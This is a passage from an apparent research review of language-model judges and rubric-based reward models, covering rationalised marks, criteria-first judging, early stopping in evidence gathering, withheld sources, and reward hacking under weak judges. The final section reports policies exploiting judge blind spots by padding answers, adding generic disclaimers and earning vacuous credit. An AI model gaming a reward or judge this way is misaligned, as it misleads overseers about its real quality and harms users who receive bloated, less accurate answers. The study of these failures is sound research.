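| STEP-GRM without checks on single criteria | 75.56 | 56.45 | 32.47 |

When the judge was rewarded only for picking the right winner, it did so more often, but its marks on individual criteria became less accurate and its criteria became less like the human ones. A developer who tracked only how often it picked the right winner would have seen steady improvement and missed both declines.

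These results fit post-hoc rationalisation but don't establish it. The judge could also have become careless in its marking because its training never rewarded accurate marks. If it fits its marks to a winner it has already chosen, its wrong marks should mostly favour that winner, but the figures don't show which answer they favour. The measurement also relied on a language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to turn the human comments into reference evaluations and compare the judges with them. Marks were checked only on criteria that matched a human one, so the judges weren't all tested on the same criteria.

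### How STEP-GRM supervises the criteria

STEP-GRM, the researchers' remedy, adds two signals to the reward for the right winner. One comes from a reference rubric, a good list of criteria that the judge doesn't see while it writes its evaluation. Afterwards, the same model calculates how probable each token of that evaluation, a word or part of a word, would have been with the reference rubric in view. For token $z_t$, let $p^+$ be its probability with the rubric and $p$ its probability without. The token then gets the weight

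$$g_t=\sigma\!\left(5\,\log\frac{p^+}{p}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the rubric doubles a token's probability, the weight is about 0.97, and if it halves the probability, the weight is about 0.03. Training then mainly reinforces the tokens that the rubric makes more likely, so the judge gradually learns to write similar criteria without it.

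The other signal comes from a small separate model that judges one criterion at a time. It receives only the request, the two answers and that criterion, so it can't copy the judge's marks or choice of winner. The researchers keep this model's parameters frozen while the judge learns. The judge earns a reward equal to the share of its marks that agree with the frozen model's. Suppose the judge names A the winner and marks it better on all five criteria, while the frozen model prefers A on two, prefers B on one and rates the other two as ties. The judge then earns 0.4 for its marks instead of 1, even if A is the better answer.

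Removing the reference rubrics left the match with human criteria below its starting level, and removing the frozen model did the same to the accuracy of individual marks. The reference rubrics matter more for blind spots, because the frozen model can mark only the criteria that the judge chose to write. Even with both the rubrics and the frozen model, the match with human criteria reached only 35.25%, and the judge still read both answers before it wrote its list.

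The frozen model could have learned from rationalised marks. Its training examples came from the larger model, which marked the criteria and named a winner in the same evaluation. The researchers kept only evaluations that named the right winner. But the improvement on HelpSteer3, where the reference came from human feedback, suggests that most of what the frozen model learned was sound.

Chen and colleagues also used their larger STEP-GRM judge to train a policy, which averaged 48.8% on two benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for the best policies trained with other reward models. They did not train a policy with the version of the judge that was rewarded only for naming winners, so we don't know how much of the gain came from better marks on the criteria.

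### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Other judges state their marks and then reach a verdict that those marks don't account for. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the verdict $o$ from the five marks $f_1,\dots,f_5$:

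$$o=\beta_0+\beta_1f_1+\cdots+\beta_5f_5+\varepsilon$$

Each $\beta$ measures how much its criterion counts, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the verdict the marks don't explain. They also tried a version with squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever version predicted better.

The unexplained share of the variation in verdicts was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with written reasoning and about 90% without. These are old models, and people had fixed the five criteria in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current judges depart from criteria they chose themselves.

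The method may also overstate the problem. The judges were told to consider how much each criterion should count for each kind of request, but the equation uses the same weights for every request. If a judge sensibly gave more weight to correctness for a coding question and to style for a poem, the equation would fail to explain some of its verdicts.

A large unexplained share is a different fault from rationalisation. If a judge fits its marks to a winner it has already chosen, the marks will predict the verdict very well. GPT-4o-mini's lower figure could therefore mean that it follows the criteria more closely or that it adjusts its marks to match its verdicts. To tell which, a developer needs an independent check of the marks, such as the frozen model in STEP-GRM.

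Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "halo effect", in which judges scoring several criteria give similar marks on all of them. Some correlation is natural, since a strong model tends to write answers that are both correct and complete. But if a judge's mark for style mostly repeats its general impression of the answer, adding a criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge examines it.

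### When the criteria leave the winner open

A list of criteria may not determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the example of a person who asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets the two that the other fails. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the criteria about options and cost have a combined weight of 0.7, and B wins by the same margin if the criteria about choosing one option and being brief do.

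Let $x_k$ be 1 if A is better on criterion $k$, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\cdots+w_dx_d>0$$

for every set of weights that the rubric allows. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't support and fails to state the extra assumption behind its choice. An answer-first judge can make that assumption after it has seen which answer would benefit.

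To separate this from mistakes in reading the answers, the researchers gave six open-weight models the exact results on every criterion. The models were told to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer had an advantage, they had to reply that the winner was undetermined. The instructions forbade deciding by how many criteria each answer won. With reasoning switched off, the models still named winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts, although they handled all the other cases correctly. The 577 choices that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the labels of the two answers all went to the answer that won more criteria.

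Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in a related test, where three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers and had no rule for conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 cases and gave no reason for its trade-off in 119 of them. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. The researchers also changed the output format, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

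Even with an explicit rule, a judge's marks can show no conflict between criteria where people see one. In one test on pairs of answers for which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases. Each time, its verdict followed correctly from its own marks, which contained no conflict. The test can't show whether it assessed the answers differently from the people or adjusted its marks to reach a verdict.

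The same doubt applies to people. Pan and colleagues analysed 2,707 comparisons in which people rated two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and chose an overall winner. When raters had marked one answer higher overall, they chose the other only 0.6% of the time. That figure rose to 28.8% when the researchers replaced each rater's marks with the average from three other raters. The raters may have seen real differences in the answers, or some may have adjusted their marks to suit an overall preference.

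### Committing to the criteria first

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) directly tested whether people change their hiring criteria to suit a favoured applicant. In three studies, participants assessed men and women for jobs that people associate with one gender. They changed their view of what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. An evaluator who prefers a man for police chief, for example, can stress toughness if he is tough and communication skills if he communicates well. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

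Later evidence on the main finding is much less clear. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, 2020) repeated parts of the original research with a larger sample and did not replicate the discrimination against women. Male evaluators favoured female applicants, especially if the researchers had made the men feel objective, and participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the women. The researchers suggest that some participants recognised the purpose of the study and wanted to avoid appearing sexist. Although the bias reversed, some people may still have fitted their criteria to the applicant they preferred.

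The new experiment did not retest whether committing to criteria first reduces bias. Support for that idea comes from a 2019 study by Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants evaluated research on whether children do better in day care or at home. Those who had not committed to standards for good research were more critical of a study's methods when its results contradicted their beliefs, but this bias disappeared among those who had committed beforehand. The study is stronger evidence than the hiring experiment because it was large and Ebersole registered the predictions in advance, although it concerns a different kind of judgement.

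Committing to criteria first prevents people from changing their standards, but it doesn't make the standards complete. In the hiring experiment, participants committed before they learned the applicant's gender, which should have had no bearing on the decision. A criteria-first judge, however, commits before it sees any of the answer, including flaws that should affect the criteria, such as the raw-egg icing.

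### Testing the order in AI judges

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, come close to testing whether AI judges also benefit from committing first. They had one model, Qwen3-Max, score answers in three ways: without stating criteria, with criteria that it wrote for each answer after reading it, and with a single list that it wrote from the question alone and used for every answer. The benchmarks have different numbers of answers per question, and the figures are percentages of correct judgements:

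| Criteria | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Written after reading each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| Written from the question alone | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

Criteria written from the question alone did best on all three benchmarks, though by no more than 1.5 points over criteria written after reading the answer. The difference was larger when Hu and colleagues trained a judge of each kind and used each one to train the same policy, with eight answers per question. On creative writing tasks from Arena-Hard, which another strong model judges, the policy scored 49.1 with the criteria-first judge and 39.9 with the answer-first judge. On the original Arena-Hard, it scored 77.6 and 72.1, respectively.

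These comparisons change two things at once, because the criteria-first judge both writes its list before reading the answers and uses the same list for all of them. If an answer-first judge marks one recipe on decoration and another on food safety, a 9 for the first and a 6 for the second don't show which recipe is better. A shared list avoids this problem whether the judge writes it before or after reading the answers. Hu and colleagues stress consistency, and the criteria-first advantage does grow with the number of answers per question. Their criteria-first instructions also let the judge adjust a score for something the list doesn't cover, so the answer still has some influence on what the judge considers.

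One way to separate the effect of reading the answer first from the effect of inconsistent lists is to have the judge write a new list for each answer while seeing only the question. If these lists do as badly as the ones written after reading the answer, the problem is inconsistency. If they do as well as the shared list, the problem is reading the answer first.

Swapping lists would measure the answer's influence more directly. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers to the same question, and let $R(y)$ and $R(y')$ be the lists that the judge writes after reading each of them. A fresh copy of the judge then scores $y$ with both lists. The average difference is

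$$D=\mathbb{E}\big[S(y,R(y))-S(y,R(y'))\big]$$

The judge wrote both lists after reading an answer, so the lists differ only in which answer it read. A positive $D$ means the judge tends to choose criteria that the answer it read meets. In the earlier example, half of all answers meet requirements 1 to 5, the other half meet 6 to 10, and the judge lists only requirements met by the answer it read. Every answer therefore scores 1.0 with its own list. With the list of another answer drawn at random, it scores 1.0 half the time and 0 half the time, so $D$ is 0.5.

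A negative $D$ would mean that the judge finds more faults when it has read the answer first. That could be an advantage, since the raw-egg icing should lower the recipe's score. The experiment therefore also needs a reference score for the answer's quality, so that we can see which list brings the judge's score closer to it.

Researchers could test whether the order of information within an answer affects a judge's choice of criteria by moving a striking strength or flaw from the beginning to the end, much as the diagnosis experiment did with a misleading finding. An answer-first judge and a criteria-first judge would both score the two versions. The move can affect only how the criteria-first judge applies its criteria, because it chose them before seeing the answer. If the answer-first judge's scores change more, the extra change probably comes from its choice of criteria. Comparing its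 criteria for the two versions would show which ones it added or dropped.

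## When a judge stops gathering evidence

A judge that gathers its own evidence has to decide which checks to run and when to stop. Suppose it has to assess a research report with many citations. It can check that the links open, that the cited authors exist and that the sources are recent. It can also open a source and check whether the source supports the claim. A log of the judge's work would list these as four checks, but the last is worth far more than the others.

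### How much a passed check reveals

Suppose the judge starts with a 50% belief that the report is good. Let $a_i$ be the probability that a good report passes check $i$, and $b_i$ the probability that a bad one does. If the checks are independent for reports of the same quality, each pass multiplies the odds by $a_i/b_i$, just as each finding did in the cirrhosis example. After $n$ passes, the judge's belief $P$ satisfies

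$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{a_1}{b_1}\times\cdots\times\frac{a_n}{b_n}$$

Suppose a good report passes each of the three easy checks with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.8. Each pass multiplies the odds that the report is good by 1.125, so three passes raise the judge's belief that it is good from 50% to about 59%. If a good report passes the source check with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, a single pass raises that belief from 50% to about 82%. The judge would need 13 easy passes in a row to reach 82%.

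Easy checks seldom fail, so passing three of them feels more thorough than it is. A judge that approves a report after three easy passes approves 73% of good reports and 51% of bad ones. A judge whose only check is to open the source approves 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones.

The judge may also overestimate what its checks reveal. If it assumes that bad reports pass each easy check only half the time, three passes raise its belief that the report is good to 85%, when it should be 59%. If the three checks are the same check reworded, and so always agree, the belief should rise only to 53%.

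Easy checks are still worth running if they take little effort, because a failure is informative. One failed easy check lowers the belief from 50% to 33%.

A stopping rule specifies when the judge stops gathering evidence. For example, the judge might approve a report once its belief that the report is good reaches 80%, and reject it once that belief falls to 20%. One source check is enough for either decision, since a pass raises the belief to at least 80% and a failure lowers it to 11%. With easy checks alone, approval takes at least 12 passes. A judge that can run only five easy checks reaches at most 64% and should report that it is uncertain. If it approves the report anyway, it makes much the same mistake as a physician who settles on a diagnosis too early. To find a check that a bad report would fail, the judge needs some idea of how the report might be bad.

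### How agentic judges choose checks and stopping points

You and colleagues describe this kind of judging as a loop. At each step $t$ the judge takes an action, such as a web search, and receives a result. It adds the result to its record of the case, $r_t$, and uses the new record to choose the next action. At step $T$ it stops and derives a verdict from the record:

$$\text{action}_t=\text{choose}(r_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=\text{update}(r_t,\ \text{action}_t,\ \text{result}_t),\qquad \text{verdict}=\text{decide}(r_T)$$

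The developer can fix $T$ in advance or let it depend on what the judge finds.

Among the 34 tool-using judges that were classified by hand, the most common tools run code or search for information. Some judges follow fixed rules, such as sending every mathematical claim to a solver. Others start from the text alone and search only if the evidence looks weak. More adaptive judges use each result to choose the next call, or run tests to produce new evidence. Searching only when the evidence looks weak saves money, but whether the judge looks further then depends on its first impression. If a report is fluent and has plenty of citations, the judge may never open any of them.

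Some judges stop when they finish a planned list of checks, and others when the evidence seems sufficient. Panels of judges often stop when they agree or when another round of discussion changes nothing. You et al. warn that none of these signals establishes that a judge's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. For example, judges that have all run the same three easy checks could agree at once, when they should still be only 59% sure.

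Some systems take part of the decision away from the agent. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a small separate network scores how sufficient the evidence is. The agent stops when the score passes a threshold or after a maximum number of steps. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026), which assesses agents that operate a computer, can send a second model to inspect unresolved points and can return "uncertain" instead of a verdict.

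Agents can also stop too late. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), when tool-using agents stop searching, it is rarely because they have judged their own results useless.

Judges that gather evidence have no general advantage on standard benchmarks. You et al. compared five of them with three reasoning judges that do not gather evidence. On RM-Bench, a set of answer comparisons, one evidence-gathering judge that runs code scored 83.7%, but the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three reasoning judges. The judges used different underlying models, and most of the information they needed was probably already in the answers.

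Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, chose 155 tasks on which a judge should need outside evidence, such as the contents of a database after an agent has changed it. Access to tools and a live copy of the environment raised the judges' F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.13 on average, to 0.72. This shows that gathering outside evidence helps on such tasks, but not whether the judges gathered enough. You and colleagues note that the common benchmarks don't separately measure how well a judge decides when to stop.

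### Models that commit too early as clinicians

The most direct measurements of early stopping come from medicine. The models in the next two studies acted as clinicians, so their error rates can't be taken as error rates for judges.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from a US collection and an African one, with the correct option removed from half of the questions. The instructions allowed the models to abstain, and a separate "safety" version required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

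The researchers also used 861 HealthBench conversations and 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. Here the safety version told models to express uncertainty if they lacked information and to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent. The table shows how often each model committed itself when it should not have, in percent, without and with the safety instruction:

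| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US questions, correct option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| African questions, correct option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| Patient conversations | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

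The safety instruction helped every model on every test, but all five still committed themselves on more than half of the adversarial requests. Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions, partly by becoming too cautious, since it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the answerable questions.

In one adversarial request, a five-year-old has a fever and several classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety instruction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

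The models detected danger more reliably than missing information. When a patient's question lacked important details but seemed harmless, they answered without requesting them 81% of the time on average. When a question with missing details suggested an emergency, they responded with too little caution only 19% of the time. Similarly, the rubric writers that Qin and colleagues tested handled false premises better than thin evidence.

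Handler and colleagues use "premature closure" broadly, for any inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. A model answering a multiple-choice question has no further evidence to request, so that test measures its willingness to abstain rather than when it decides to stop searching. The tests also don't seem to measure a single trait, since Claude Opus 4.7 did worst of the five models on the multiple-choice questions and best on the adversarial requests. The figures for the open-ended tests depend on labels from GPT-5.4, which also judged its own answers. The experiments ended in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

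*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) presents OncoRounds, a test in which models have to search for information. It has 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each with three rounds, from the first appointment to the plan for long-term treatment. At each turn, a model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan.

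The best of the 32 models scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. In the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the third they obtained 26%, and several requested only one or two items, although that round contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that requesting more would have raised their scores, because models with more medical knowledge may also be better at choosing what to request.

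All 32 models scored lowest on the list of alternative diagnoses, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. The researchers concede that alternatives are the most subjective part to score. But weak alternatives may also help explain why the models' searches were short, if hypotheses guide a model's requests as they guide a physician's.

The evidence that the models anchored on their first diagnosis is weaker. Of 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 66% were still not fully correct in the third. But the third round required a much more precise diagnosis, and 51% of the diagnoses that had been correct at first also lost full marks. In most of those cases, the model had the right disease but not the exact subtype. Another language model searched 1,008 records of the models' reasoning for cognitive errors and found at least one in only 8.8% of them.

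The written reasoning usually looked good, and 91% of the records scored above the high-quality threshold on a rubric for clinical reasoning. A developer who reads a judge's explanation to check whether the judge searched enough will probably face the same problem, because an explanation can be coherent even when it rests on a third of the evidence.

### Judges denied the source

A judge can also miss evidence because the developer never gave it access. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the same judges with and without the material an answer was supposed to follow. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. Without the passages, the judge found no error in three attempts. With them, it pointed out that one passage gives a range of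 $100 to $300 per square foot.

No amount of reasoning could reliably have found that error from the answer alone. Let $w$ be the source material, $y$ an answer and $a(y,w)$ the correct verdict on it. Let $h(w)$ be what the judge gets to see of the source. The judge can be right in every case only if

$$h(w)=h(w')\ \Rightarrow\ a(y,w)=a(y,w')\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Two sources should look the same to the judge only if they call for the same verdict on every answer. The reply about the house is correct if the passages give no price and wrong if they do. A judge that doesn't see the passages receives the same input in both cases.

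Kumar and colleagues tested whether a better judge can make up for a missing source document with its own knowledge. They ran three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims the judge flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the document did far better than the best one without it. Three judges are too few to establish how much a more capable model could infer without the source.

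Missing evidence also leads judges to flag correct work. One judge of news summaries flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it didn't have the article, and 31% when it did. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the outcome of an agent's work had a false-alarm rate of 33%, although it had been told that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure.

Such accusations do damage if a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required length, and a program counted how many constraints the revised responses met:

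| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge without the instruction | 70% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge with the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of failed constraints from the program | 90% |

The judge that did not see the instruction caused the models to break 331 constraints they had already met and to fix only 90. Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, but hiding only the constraints was nearly as harmful, lowering the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points on 300 of the responses. On factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source, its reports lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%. Simply asking for a revision lowered it to 74%, so the reports may have added little harm. No model was trained in these experiments.

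Extra material can make a judge less accurate. Adding a correct reference summary to the news article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the judge flagged accurate sentences that the summary didn't include. A wrong source of similar length raised the number of false accusations per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. With only the sentences of the right source closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source. A judge that gathers its own evidence may therefore be able to stop early without missing many more errors, provided that it finds the right passage first.

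Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who argued that a regulator that senses only errors, and not their causes, can never be perfect. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The researchers wrote down 83 testable claims in advance and tested 81. Of these, 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Four of the failed claims used measures such as the variety of possible answers to predict results on individual items. Their correlations were between −0.10 and 0.02, below the 0.15 to 0.30 the researchers had required. The argument about the house and the measured difference between judges with and without the source do not depend on the theory.

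### Evidence the judge could have fetched

When a developer withholds the passages about the house, the remedy is to supply them. If the judge can open the passages but doesn't, the problem is how it searches, and access alone won't fix it. There is much less evidence about this second failure.

The closest experiment is in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026), which tested judges that look for harm done by agents operating a computer. One version of the judge could inspect the computer afterwards but did not see the record of what the agent had done and said. Another had the same tools and also received the record. Over 150 cases, the judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls without the record and 12.6 with it.

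The judge with the record had strictly more information available but missed more harm. Both versions wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless cases, so the record didn't reduce false alarms either. A plausible explanation is that the record seemed to answer the question, so the judge gathered less evidence itself. But the record could also have changed how the judge interpreted what it found, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter search caused the misses.

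Often a judge both stops gathering evidence too early and lacks access to some of the evidence it needs. The judge in *OpenComputer* (2026) reads the log of an agent's work, picks the few steps most likely to contain evidence and looks at screenshots of them. It can request more screenshots if it considers those insufficient. Its verdict matched that of human reviewers on 95 of 120 tasks, while a hand-coded program that reads the application's state matched on 113. Some of the judge's errors may have occurred because it didn't request more screenshots. In other cases, no screenshot would have helped because the decisive text had scrolled out of view.

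To tell whether a judge lacks evidence or uses it badly, a developer could wait until the judge stops, then give it everything it could have fetched and ask for a new verdict. If many wrong verdicts become right, the judge stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place. If they stay wrong even though the evidence is sufficient, the problem is how the judge uses it.

### Evidence the judge already has

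Judges often overlook failures in material they have in front of them. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that research a question and write a report. They copied records of the agents' work and the finished reports, and had a language model plant one failure in each copy. Two people confirmed each failure was there. A judge then scored the original and the damaged copy separately, and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

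Across 472 pairs, the best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of failures in the agents' reasoning, 54.5% of failures in their use of tools and 47.5% of failures in their reports. Equal scores count as misses, so a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than guessing. These results mean that many planted failures had no effect on the score, so training would not penalize a policy for them.

Structural errors were easier to catch than errors about evidence. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 structural errors in tool use but only 37% of the groundedness failures, where the evidence doesn't support what the agent did. To catch groundedness failures, a judge has to compare one part of the record with another.

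Showing GPT-5.4 a single step or passage instead of the whole text raised its success rate from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning and from 38.0% to 55.3% on reports. The judge had less material to work with, so a lack of evidence can't explain its earlier misses. However, the researchers knew where the planted failure was. A judge in actual use would have to check every step or passage to get the same benefit, which costs more to run, and it could still miss failures visible only in the text as a whole, such as a report that drifts off topic.

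Some judges notice the decisive evidence and rule against it anyway. In one test in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict, and their instructions allowed them to answer that the evidence was mixed. Most judges had usually listed the counterevidence in the cases where they wrongly took one side. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 such cases and 13 of 37. When a judge had already listed the counterevidence, it would not have learned anything new about the other side from a longer search.

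## What training against a judge does to its blind spots

To test whether policies exploit a judge's errors and blind spots, researchers train a policy on one judge's scores and periodically have a stronger judge score the same answers. They look for the point where the two scores start to diverge because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias only shifts a judge's whole curve up or down.

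### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were never used in training. On a separate set of graded answers, the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

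Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked what share of them the panel rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

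| Field | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Any judge that makes mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria, so the steady rates under the strong judge could be ordinary error that the policy never learned to exploit. Even a rising rate is ambiguous, because it can come from more false credits or fewer genuine ones. With 39 false and 61 genuine new credits, the rate is 39%. If the false credits stay at 39 and the genuine ones fall to 21, the rate is 65%. The weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. The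 strong judge's score and the panel's rose together.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The original model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge rose to 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. A developer who stopped training with the weak judge at step 200 would therefore have kept the whole gain. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

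In these cases, the criterion was on the list and the judge misapplied it. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 such errors into three groups. In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted content that was merely related to what the criterion required. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version called "vacuous credit", in which empty assurances or generic safety advice earn a high mark without any of the required content.

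The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more of the loosely relevant material that judges already tended to accept, without needing to discover any special trick. The similarity between the mixes may be partly an artefact, though, because the errors were described by a language model that was told to state only the logical structure of each one and leave out its subject matter.

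Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers per question, and calculated how probable it would have found the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question and rubric})\big]$$

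The average is per token. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the policy already writes much as it would if given the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But $\Delta$ compares the policy only with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect requirements missing from the rubric.

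### When the rubric lacks the criterion

The panel can't reveal a missing criterion either if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three panel models compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge, with and without the rubric. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

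The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A stronger judge applies the existing criteria more accurately, but it doesn't add any. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and 8.6% went to those that penalize errors or unwanted content. The researchers suggest this is because people and models can list what an answer should include, but can hardly list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

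During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the criteria's weights, the rise added about 13.4 points to the overall score and the fall subtracted about 0.2, so training put almost no pressure on the policy to stop the decline. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add such a disclaimer to any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge.

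The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the policy met more of the "include this" criteria on a given question, its answer tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones, but not a larger share of false ones. The extra errors evidently came from making more claims, and the rubric had few ways to penalize those errors.

These results depend on how the judges without a rubric defined quality. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table and required them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Part of the preference for the original model therefore comes from those instructions. No people compared the answers. Still, the qualities that fell are ones most patients would care about, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the change in overall quality.

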